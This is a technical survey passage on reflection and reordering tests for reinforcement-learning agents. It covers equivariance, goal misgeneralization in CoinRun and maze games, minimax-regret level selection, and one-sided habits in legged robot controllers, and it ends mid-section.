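# Mirrored and Reordered Environments as Tests of Brittle Habits in Learned Agents

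## What a reflection or reordering test measures

Reflection and reordering tests check whether a learned agent relies on a direction or position that is irrelevant to its task. For example, a robot arm might learn to fetch a cup that is always on its right during training. It could do this by finding the cup or by always swinging right and closing its gripper, and its training record would look the same either way. Only the first method still works when the cup is on the left. A reflection test runs the agent on the task and on its left-right mirror image and compares the results. A reordering test compares the agent's choice from a list before and after the list is shuffled. A program that picks the best of five search results should pick the same one both times.

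Researchers usually describe such agents in terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a numerical reward. The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the table, the cup and the mechanics of the arm. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, say 1 when the gripper lifts the cup and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, usually with later rewards reduced by a factor γ (gamma, between 0 and 1) per step so that a quick success counts for more than a slow one. The policy π is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

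### Symmetry of a task

A symmetry of a task, written g, is a change of states and actions together that leaves the dynamics and the reward as they were. As van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, write it (in slightly heavier notation), two equations must hold for every state s, action a and next state s′:

R(s, a) = R(gs, ga)

T(s′ | s, a) = T(gs′ | gs, ga)

R is the reward and T is the probability of landing in s′. Their example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Flipping the picture horizontally and swapping "push left" with "push right" turns a pole falling to the right into a pole falling to the left, with the same physics and reward. The idea is older than deep learning. Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes*, treated it for single agents and for several agents learning together.

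Both equations need checking, because a transformation can satisfy one and break the other. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) gives an example with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Swapping the Ant's front and back legs does not change the physics, but it turns forward motion into backward motion at the same speed, so the forward-progress part of the reward changes sign. Swapping the left and right limbs of the simulated Humanoid, by contrast, leaves the reward unchanged.

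### The two conditions

If g is a symmetry, the best achievable return is the same from the mirrored start as from the original, so the mirrored task is equally hard. If the agent does worse there, the cause is the agent.

The weaker condition is equal expected return on the original and the transformed task. The stronger condition concerns the individual actions:

π(ga | gs) = π(a | s)

An output is equivariant if it changes in step with the input, so that "left" becomes "right" when the scene flips. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. A policy for fetching cups should be equivariant under reflection, and an estimate of the robot's chance of success should be invariant.

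Equivariance implies equal average return. The probability of a run is a product of factors π(a | s) and T(s′ | s, a), one pair per step, and each factor equals its mirrored counterpart. Every run therefore has a mirror-image run with the same probability and the same rewards, so the average returns are equal. Equal return does not imply equivariance, because an agent can earn the same return on both sides without mirroring its behavior.

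(Equivariance also does not mean that the agent moves symmetrically. Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain*, point out that a walk, with the two legs out of phase, and a gallop, with both sides in step, can both come from a symmetric policy. What matters is that the mirrored pose gets the mirrored action.)

Reordering tests work the same way, with permutations in place of reflections. Suppose an agent sees the tools A, B and C in that order and picks B, which is in slot 2. If the order changes to C, A, B, it should pick slot 3. The slot number should be equivariant, meaning that it changes with the order, while the chosen item should be invariant. An agent that answers "slot 2" again has switched from B to A even though only the order changed, which is position bias.

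A reflection or reordering test can reveal an error even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. If two answers should agree and don't, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this reasoning to chess engines and forecasting models. Agreement proves much less, since a model can be wrong both times.

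### A small gridworld

The agent moves on a grid five cells wide and three high. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the cup is in the top right corner, two cells to the right and two up. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the cup gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The shortest route takes four moves, so with γ = 0.9 and no discount on the first move, its return is 0.9³ = 0.729.

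The reflection g swaps the columns about the middle one, for the agent and the cup alike, and swaps left with right. Up and down stay as they are. The two symmetry equations hold, since a step right in the original grid and a step left in the mirrored one lead to mirrored cells and pay the same. Here are four possible agents:

| Agent | Moves, cup top right | Moves, cup top left | Return, original | Return, mirrored |
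|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-seeker | right, right, up, up | left, left, up, up | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Route-changer | right, right, up, up | up, up, left, left | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Corner-goer | right, right, up, up | right, right, up, up | 0.729 | 0 |
| Ditherer | right, right, up, up | up, down, up, down, and so on | 0.729 | 0 |

If every training attempt has the cup at top right, these four agents are indistinguishable. Only the cup-seeker is equivariant. The route-changer violates equivariance on its first move, where π(right | s) = 1 but π(left | gs) = 0, but performs no worse for it. The corner-goer and the ditherer violate equivariance and do perform worse.

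### Mirroring the image and the actions together

To mirror a task for an agent that sees through a camera, as many do, the tester has to move the actual objects, or else flip the image and also convert the agent's output, so that its "left" reaches the motors as "right". Suppose a cup is on the right and the tester flips only the image. A robot with the proper skill sees the cup on the left, reaches left and fails the test, while a robot with a blind habit of reaching right picks up the cup and passes.

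The same mistake can spoil training. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that flipping pictures is harmless when a network only has to name the object in them. For an agent that acts, a flipped observation reverses the rewards for moving left and moving right, so the agent learns from a false signal. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, randomly reflected the camera image at every step of simulated robot-arm tasks while keeping the correct action the same. A network with built-in equivariance, which had beaten ordinary networks on the unmodified tasks, barely learned, while an ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

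Flipping a camera's picture shows what the camera would see if the scene were flipped only if the mirror plane contains the camera's line of sight. If the camera is mounted off to one side, the two images differ. Wang and colleagues distinguish transforming the objects from transforming the image, mainly using the example of rotation. Under a tilted camera, rotating the objects on a table produces a different image from rotating the photograph. As they lowered the camera from directly overhead, the advantage of matching image transformations to actions shrank, most of all between 30 and 15 degrees. One way to make this matching easier is to express the robot's actions in the image itself. *Pix2Act* (2026), a method for training robot arms, describes each movement as it would appear in each camera's picture, so any transformation of the picture also applies to the movement.

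### When a difference is not a fault

Some states are their own mirror image. If the cup is straight ahead with a post in the way, for example, going round the left side is exactly as good as going round the right. At such a state gs = s, so equivariance requires the agent to choose left and right with equal probability. An agent that always goes round the same side violates equivariance but still fetches the cup every time, so equivariance seems far too strict as a standard of competence.

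Learned agents do settle. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, looked at every position where two moves were equally good and measured the gap between the probabilities the policy gave them. An even split would score 0 and a fixed choice 1. If every split were equally likely, the average would be 0.5. It was between 0.70 and 0.81, even though Charniak had built mirror symmetry into the learner. (There is no contradiction. "Sideways first, then up" is a strong preference, and it survives reflection perfectly well.)

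In other tasks, direction matters. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave a robot arm two jobs. Stacking a green triangle on a blue cube is the same job when the scene is mirrored. Sorting meant pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the red cube should still go left in the mirrored scene. They trained a network whose action always flips with the scene, and varied the share c of stacking jobs. Their theory predicts a maximum success rate of 0.5 + 0.5c for such a network, which is 0.5 for sorting alone, and the measured rates followed this limit closely. Digit recognition shows the same problem. A network whose output stays the same when an image is rotated or flipped recognised 63% of printed 6s and 76% of printed 9s, against 95% and 96% for an ordinary network, because an upside-down 6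 looks much like a 9.

Text, traffic rules and chess all have directions of this kind. In chess, pawns move one way and castling depends on where the king and rook began, so Fluri and colleagues rotate and flip only positions without pawns or castling rights. The tester can sometimes restore the symmetry by changing the instruction too. For example, a mirrored sorting job is a fair comparison if "red to the left" becomes "red to the right".

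The body or the terrain may also be lopsided. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, use a gridworld that is symmetric about a diagonal, so that going east from one cell matches going north from its mirror image. They then make a move east succeed with probability 0.9 and a move north with probability 0.8. Crossing six cells now takes 6.7 moves on average going east and 7.5 going north, and even a perfect agent would show that gap. Real robots have many such asymmetries, and Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, argue that real environments almost never have exact symmetry. They also prove that a local asymmetry can have effects elsewhere. If a learner treats a lopsided task as symmetric, its error about the value of an action can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the bound on the error in a single step, which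 is a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. One obstacle or one weak motor could therefore account for a difference in return some distance away.

The tester also has to rule out chance as an explanation. A policy that picks actions at random can act differently on two runs of the unchanged scene, and the rate at which it does so is the noise floor.

### Different path, lost skill, wrong goal

Once those explanations are ruled out, a difference between the two runs can still mean several things. The agent that changed routes in the small grid succeeded just as often, so its preference is harmless unless the path itself matters, as it would for a robot that always swings its elbow towards the person on its left. The agent that dithered lost its skill. The agent that went to the corner walked efficiently to where the cup used to be and stopped. This last pattern is goal misgeneralization, in which an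 agent in a new setting stays competent but pursues something other than the goal it was trained for.

The agent that dithers and the agent that goes to the corner both score 0, so telling them apart requires looking at where they went. Charniak did this in 7-by-7 grids where the test goals stood in places that no training game had used. The goals were moved rather than mirrored, but the same two failures appeared. Agents that learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates the return of each move and takes the move with the highest estimate, finished only 5 to 9% of the test games. Almost all of the failures ended in a loop, where the top-rated move was up in one cell and down in the cell above it. Agents with a single training goal also still headed for that goal, wherever the new one was, so one agent can evidently show both faults.

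### Why training leaves the habit in place

A brittle habit can survive training because training adjusts a policy according to the return it earns in the situations it meets. If the cup is always on the right, "go to the cup" and "go right" earn the same return, so training does not penalise the second rule. More training of the same kind does not help. Charniak observes that learning not to walk into a wall on the right does not by itself teach an agent about a wall on the left. His agents already saw the grid from their own point of view, and after a single training game they finished 35% of the test games. The figure rose to 89% when he made the network share what it learned across rotations and reflections.

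## CoinRun and the maze: agents that learned a direction instead of a goal

More varied training is the obvious remedy for a habit that training never penalises. Procedural generation provides that variety easily. A program builds each level of a game from a random seed, an integer that determines every random choice in the level, so a designer can generate as many different levels as there are integers. Procgen, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019, is a set of 16 arcade-style games built this way. Researchers use it to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen.

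CoinRun is one of the 16 Procgen games. The agent sees the screen and runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. The layout, enemies and artwork change from level to level, but the agent always starts on the left and the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

The usual check for generalization is to train on some levels and test on others. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 CoinRun levels with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). The agents averaged 9.3 out of 10 on those levels and 8.5 on new ones. The good score on new levels doesn't establish that the agents learned to look for coins, because the coin is at the right-hand end of those levels too, so an agent that simply runs right would score just as well.

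### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found a way to tell these two agents apart. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still got past the obstacles and enemies, so they had kept their skill but were using it to go to the wrong place. These experiments were the first to demonstrate this failure, called goal misgeneralization, in deep reinforcement learning.

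An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes failures harder to count. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, as a baseline for a policy that ignores the coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin apparently influenced them a little, though usually not enough to change where they went.

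They then trained more agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of its training levels. Random placement in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. A small amount of variety in the coin's position mostly taught the agents to pursue the coin, which a huge variety of platforms and enemies had not done.

### The end wall and the critic

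The agents might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end, where the coin always was in training, rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, so that an agent could continue past it. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and walked through it every time.

A PPO agent has two parts: an actor, which is the policy that chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than the critic had estimated. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

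In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going right. The critic had learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned about the coin. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior on these levels.

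### The corner of the maze

The same researchers also changed Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. The original game puts the cheese in a random place, but they always put it in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it for the test, the mouse still went to that corner.

They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around that corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which surprised them because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese. The comparison with CoinRun is loose because the games are different, but it suggests that an agent may learn more from a few goals in completely new places than from many goals close to the usual one.

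Agents can also learn to pursue a color rather than a place. In another version of the maze, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. No reflection test would reveal this preference, because mirroring the maze doesn't change its colors.

In a third game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, but it was rewarded only for opening the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals like this when the substitute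 is simpler to learn than the real goal or comes up more often.

### Measuring whether an agent has a goal

Saying that an agent "pursues the wrong goal" involves some interpretation, and Langosco and colleagues propose a way to make it precise. Take the path τ that an agent followed, and compare two explanations of it:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if something was trying to reach a goal, averaged over the possible goals.
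- p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if something was following a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over the possible rules.

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ).

The test used a 20 by 20 grid, with scripted paths in place of trained agents. One kind of path went efficiently to where the goal used to be. Its negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the other (lower means a better fit), and the method gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-seeker had produced it. Another kind wandered at random until it crossed a familiar route. Its figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of a goal-seeker was about 7%.

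So the definition separates a wrong goal from a lost skill, at least for paths written to be clear examples of each. It is hard to use on anything bigger, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable and someone has to decide in advance which goals are plausible. For CoinRun, the evidence is just where the agents went.

### What a reflected level would add

All of these tests move or change something inside the level without reflecting the level itself. A full reflection of CoinRun would put the start on the right and the coin on the left, with every platform and enemy mirrored. The easiest way to do this is to run the original game with both the pictures and the actions flipped.

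This would separate two rules that the moved coin leaves tangled together. An agent might have learned "go right", or it might have learned "go to the far end of the level", which happens to be on the right. (The CoinRun agents see one picture at a time and remember nothing, so the second rule would have to depend on something visible, such as the way the character is facing.) Here is what each rule would do:

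| Rule | Coin moved | Whole level reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Go to the far end | Misses the coin unless it is on the way | Reaches the coin |
| Go right | Misses the coin unless it is on the way | Stays near the start and gets nothing |

The permeable wall doesn't separate the last two rules either, since both could take the agent through it. But reflection alone would not be enough, because an agent that goes to the far end would pass perfectly while ignoring the coin, so a tester needs both tests. Reflection alone would not be enough in training either. Mirroring half of the levels would make "go right" useless, but "go to the far end" would still work every time.

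Reflecting a level also keeps its difficulty the same, provided the game is symmetric. A coin in a random place may be easier or harder to reach than one at the end of the level, so a change in score may be partly due to the change in difficulty. The tester would first have to check for symmetry, for example that the character runs equally fast in both directions and that the enemies don't favour one side.

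Failure in a mirrored level could have more than one cause. An agent that has hardly ever run left may never have learned to time a jump in that direction. If it heads towards the coin and dies at the first obstacle, it lacks that skill, whereas if it pushes against the wall behind the starting point, it has a habit of running right.

In the maze, the choice of reflection matters too. A left-right reflection moves the upper right corner to the upper left, so a mouse with a habit of going to the upper right would fail. A reflection about the diagonal through the upper right corner leaves that corner in place, so the same mouse would pass.

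### How rare the informative levels can be

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies, in theory and by experiment, how few such levels would be too few.

They compare the true goal, such as "reach the cheese", with a proxy goal, such as "reach the corner". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C, as in most mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Only distinguishing levels can penalise a mouse for heading to the corner.

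Their first theorem concerns ordinary training to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In practice training never reaches the exact maximum, so they assume it stops at some policy within ε of it. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC on average.

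Suppose, for example, that 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and that training stops within 2% of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the full return on 99% of the mazes. On the remaining 1% it can lose at most 1, so its average loss is at most

0.01 × 1 = 0.01

This is less than 0.02, so training may well stop there. Suppose that in use, 90% of mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner, and that going to the corner in those mazes gives a loss of more than 0.5. The average loss is then more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the mouse does its job badly even though it was almost perfect in training.

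The theorem shows only that the habit can survive. A mouse that goes to the cheese is also within 2% of the best average. Which of the two behaviors training produces depends on the network and the learning algorithm, so experiments are needed to find out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games modelled on the ones above. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, not the top right as in the earlier maze. In another, it is usually on a dish. The third usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

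With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in both the corner game and the keys game, but only about 1% in the dish game. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule of thumb, since it would have been far too little in two of these three games.

### Choosing levels by regret

Nobody can set the right share of distinguishing levels without knowing which levels those are, and that means guessing the proxy in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the guess by using regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets:

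G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that goes to a corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, whatever the reason for its mistake.

In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as possible. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimum has an average regret of at most ε in use, for any mix of levels the adversary could have picked. This holds because the agent in the theorem can see the whole level, so some policy is best in every level and has zero regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every such mix, including the one it meets in use.

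In the example above, the mouse that heads for the corner loses more than 0.5 in only 1% of mazes. The adversary would show it only those mazes, so its regret would be more than 0.5, far above the allowed 0.02.

The adversary looks for levels with high regret rather than low scores because some levels are impossible. If a wall seals off the cheese, every policy scores 0, and an adversary looking for low scores would keep choosing that maze even though the agent can't learn anything from it. An adversary looking for high regret would avoid the maze because its regret is 0.

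### What happened with real adversaries

The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical substitutes for this adversary. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, draws levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the highest-regret levels to train on again. ACCEL also makes small edits to the levels it has kept to produce more like them.

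Both need an estimate of the best possible return. One estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. The other came from solving each level exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible in a small grid game but not in most real tasks.

In the corner game, every combination of adversary and estimator overcame the habit when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mix, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact estimator was robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. In nearly every case, the adversaries picked distinguishing levels far more often than chance, as intended.

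Another test was similar to the paired comparisons in a reflection test. The researchers took a single maze, kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed, and moved the cheese through 122 positions to map where each mouse could find it. Mice trained with better adversaries, or with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in more positions. The map also showed that a partly trained mouse is reliable in some places and not in others, which an average score would have hidden.

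The clearest failure was in the keys game, where ACCEL with the simpler estimator did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return in them by luck. If it has never done well in a level, its best return so far is close to its current return, so the estimated regret is close to zero. The adversary therefore moves on from the levels where the agent has the most to learn.

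Replay also could not prevent the wrong goal when the mix contained no distinguishing levels, because an adversary can only replay levels it has encountered. ACCEL could still prevent the wrong goal in that case, but only with edits that could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. (The edits in the main experiments could not do this.) So somebody still has to decide that the position of the cheese may vary. The method also relies on the reward being correct in these unusual levels, which is easy to arrange for cheese in a grid and may be much harder elsewhere.

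### Flipping the pictures in Procgen

Researchers have had poor results with mirrored pictures in Procgen, although mirroring looks like a much simpler way to remove a directional habit. The reason for the poor results has little to do with symmetry.

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, transformed the pictures that a PPO agent learned from, without changing the algorithm in any other way. One of their transformations flipped pictures left to right at random. Another, random cropping, cut out a random patch of the picture. These are average scores on new levels over three training runs:

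| Game | Training levels | Unchanged pictures | Flipped | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 100 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| BigFish | 200 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| StarPilot | 100 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 20.3 |
| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Flipping gave no consistent gain and sometimes hurt performance. Raileanu and colleagues then compared eight transformations in all 16 games, and flipping was the best in only one, BossFight. Even there, the agent trained with flipping did no better on new levels than plain PPO, which uses no transformation (7.5 ± 0.8 against 7.7 ± 1.0).

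Neither method flipped the actions. Laskin and colleagues changed only the pictures. Raileanu and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the agent towards two conditions, where f(s) is the transformed picture:

V(s) = V(f(s))

π(a | s) = π(a | f(s))

The first condition, equivariance, is right for a flip. The second is right for a crop or a change of color but wrong for a flip.

In CoinRun, the mistake would strengthen the habit. The agent learns from the real pictures to run right, and the penalty then trains it to run right in the mirrored pictures too, where the coin is on the left. An agent that satisfied this condition perfectly would always fail a reflection test.

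Raileanu and colleagues point out that changing only the pictures also distorts a ratio that PPO uses. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the probability it had when the agent took it, so the ratio should be exactly 1 before any update. Suppose an agent runs right with probability 0.9 in the original picture and, sensibly, 0.1 in the flipped one. If only the numerator uses the flipped picture, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, even though the policy hasn't changed. Their penalty avoids this problem by keeping the transformed pictures out of the ratio, but it still trains the agent toward the wrong action.

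So these experiments give little evidence about whether proper symmetry augmentation would help in Procgen. Proper augmentation would mirror the actions too, as researchers who train legged robots do.

### Swapped sides in Atari games

Atari games are fixed, so an agent trained on one has even less reason to learn anything beyond the usual arrangement. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, made variations of these games by editing the console's memory during play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the set to more than 224 variations of 33 games. Two of these variations swap some objects between left and right but leave the controls and the rest of the scene the same. They were tested on agents trained with different learning algorithms, including PPO, C51 and IMPALA. In Boxing, where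 the two fighters swapped starting positions, PPO's score fell from 99 to 57 and C51's from 77 to −16, while IMPALA's stayed at 94. In Fishing Derby, where the fish on the two sides changed places, PPO fell from 41 to −98 and IMPALA only from 34 to 27. The 2025 study also had 128 people play 15 of the games, and most improved on the altered versions, but it didn't test people on these two swaps, so there are no human scores to compare. IMPALA's results show that training on one fixed arrangement doesn't always produce a one-sided agent. However, the IMPALA agents also used a more complex network than most of the others, so the algorithm may not explain the difference.

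## Legged robots: symmetric bodies with one-sided skills

The CoinRun agents learned to run right because the coin was always on the right. One-sided habits in legged robots are harder to explain. A robot dog's trained controller can be much better on one side, even though the left and right legs are nearly identical and gravity and friction affect them in the same way. The reward is usually the same for stepping left and right, and trainers ask for both directions equally often.

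Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, trained a controller in simulation for the Unitree A1, a 13.5 kg four-legged robot that walks without cameras. They then tied a rope to the real robot as it stood still. It moved its legs and kept its balance when they pulled it steadily to its left, but fell when they pulled it to its right. This is a single demonstration, but a controller from another training run was weak on the opposite side and fell after slipping to the left at high speed. Since the weak side changed between training runs, a heavy leg or a worn motor can't be the whole explanation.

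ANYmal, a 55 kg four-legged robot, is also nearly symmetric front to back. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues trained it to reach a target on top of a box within a time limit, by any route. The policy learned to climb only forwards, so a robot with its back to the box would turn round first.

This habit caused problems in a similar climbing task in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024). The robot had to finish facing the way it had started, so it turned round once on the ground and again on the box. On the real robot, these fast turns often led to missteps and to failures of the terrain-mapping system.

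### How an early lead grows

Chang and colleagues explain the one-sidedness with a numerical example. Suppose 10,000 simulated robots train at once, half ordered to move right and half left. By luck, the network first learns to stay upright while moving right. The 5,000 robots going left soon fall, and the simulator restarts them with new random orders, sending 2,500 right and 2,500 left. Now 7,500 robots are practising moving right and 2,500 left. After the next round of falls, the numbers are 8,750 and 1,250.

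Left and right orders are equally likely throughout training, but robots that fall spend less time practising theirs. Left samples never disappear, because successful robots also get new orders when their time runs out. In five training runs, the ratio of left to right samples drifted well away from 1. Domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction between simulated robots, reduced the drift somewhat. These measurements confirm the imbalance but don't establish how much of the final weakness it causes.

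The climbing habit developed differently. In the version by Mittal and colleagues, the robot always faced the box at first, and they randomized its starting direction only after it had learned to climb. By then, turning round and climbing forwards already worked, so training put little pressure on the policy to learn to climb backwards. Randomizing the direction from the beginning didn't solve the problem, because the policies learned to climb sideways, which fails on higher boxes.

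### Mirroring a robot's state

The three main remedies are adding mirrored experience to the training data, penalising asymmetry, and building symmetry into the network. All of them need a rule for mirroring what the robot senses and does. The physical quantities that make up a robot's state don't all change in the same way when mirrored.

Let x point forwards, y to the robot's left and z upwards. In *Reflex*, Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a reflection as the matrix R = I − 2uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and u is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. For a left-right reflection, u = (0, 1, 0), so R reverses the sign of the y component and leaves the others unchanged. A velocity v becomes Rv, or (vx, −vy, vz). A rotation rate ω becomes −Rω, or (−ωx, ωy, −ωz), because turning left becomes turning right while pitching forwards stays the same.

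For example, a two-legged robot might have hip angles that are positive when the leg swings to the robot's left and knee angles that are positive when the knee bends.

| Quantity | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Leftward speed | 0.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s |
| Turning rate to the left | 0.3 rad/s | −0.3 rad/s |
| Left hip | 10° | 2° |
| Right hip | −2° | −10° |
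| Left knee | 40° | 15° |
| Right knee | 15° | 40° |

Mirroring swaps the left and right hip angles and reverses their signs, because a left leg held 10° out to the left becomes a right leg held 10° out to the right. The knee angles swap but keep their signs. If the action is a target angle for each joint, the same rules apply to it.

Whether a joint angle changes sign when mirrored depends on how the manufacturer measures that joint. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a table for the Unitree G1 humanoid in which every arm and leg angle changes sign as it swaps sides. Commands and surroundings must be mirrored too. An order to turn left becomes an order to turn right, and the left and right parts of the terrain map swap places.

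Sensors on the limbs add another complication. Sony's EVAL-03, a humanoid about 24 cm tall, has motion sensors on its feet, each measuring relative to its own foot. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs*, Katayama, Koda and colleagues (2025) therefore had to convert each foot's readings into the other foot's coordinates.

Mirroring a state twice should give back the original. This check catches a bad left-right swap but misses a forgotten minus sign, because a value whose sign never flips is also unchanged after two mirrorings. A better check is to simulate one step from the state and one from its mirror image, using the mirrored action in the second, and see whether the resulting states are still mirror images.

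### Mirrored experience

The simplest remedy is symmetry augmentation. For each transition (s, a, r, s′) the robot collects, where r is the reward, the program adds the mirrored transition (gs, ga, r, gs′) to the training batch alongside the original. Hoeller and colleagues used front-back and left-right reflections together, so each step of experience gave four training examples.

This is straightforward for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Mishra and colleagues used one such algorithm, MPO, on a simulated four-legged robot and slowed data collection to resemble a real robot's. In ten training runs each for walking and running, the version with mirrored data generally learned faster.

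PPO, the usual choice for legged robots, is harder to combine with mirrored data because it is on-policy. It expects to learn from actions that the current policy has just chosen, and the policy never chose the mirrored action. Suppose that a robot pushed to the right takes a rescuing step with probability 0.9, but in the mirrored situation takes the mirrored step with probability only 0.01. (Real joint commands are continuous, so these would be probability densities.) PPO divides the new probability of an action by its old one, and there are two candidates for the old one:

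- Ordinary PPO would use π_old(ga | gs) = 0.01. If an update raises the probability to 0.03, the ratio triples.
- Hoeller and colleagues instead use the probability of the original action, π_old(a | s) = 0.9. The same update then moves the ratio only from about 0.011 to 0.033.

The first choice makes the ratio extremely sensitive whenever the policy is lopsided, and it made training unstable on CartPole. Mittal and colleagues justify the second by imagining that a mirror-image policy collected the mirrored data. That policy would have chosen ga in gs with the same probability that the real policy chose a in s.

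The justification still has a gap because the method ignores that the real policy and its mirror image visit different states. This is safe only if the two policies are similar. Training therefore starts with small network weights, which keep the commands close to zero in every state. The random noise added to the commands is much larger, so the initial policy is almost symmetric. When training on CartPole started with large weights, the policies performed worse and ended up less symmetric.

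Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, also start from a nearly symmetric policy and add mirrored copies to each small batch just before the update. The original and mirrored samples then count equally in every update, which should keep the network close to symmetric.

To test the result, Mittal and colleagues compared returns on equivalent goals, such as climbing forwards and backwards, with 500 runs for each goal. This is a reflection test for most of the tasks, although the cube task, in which three robot fingers reposition a cube, uses rotations. The gap is the largest difference in return between equivalent goals:

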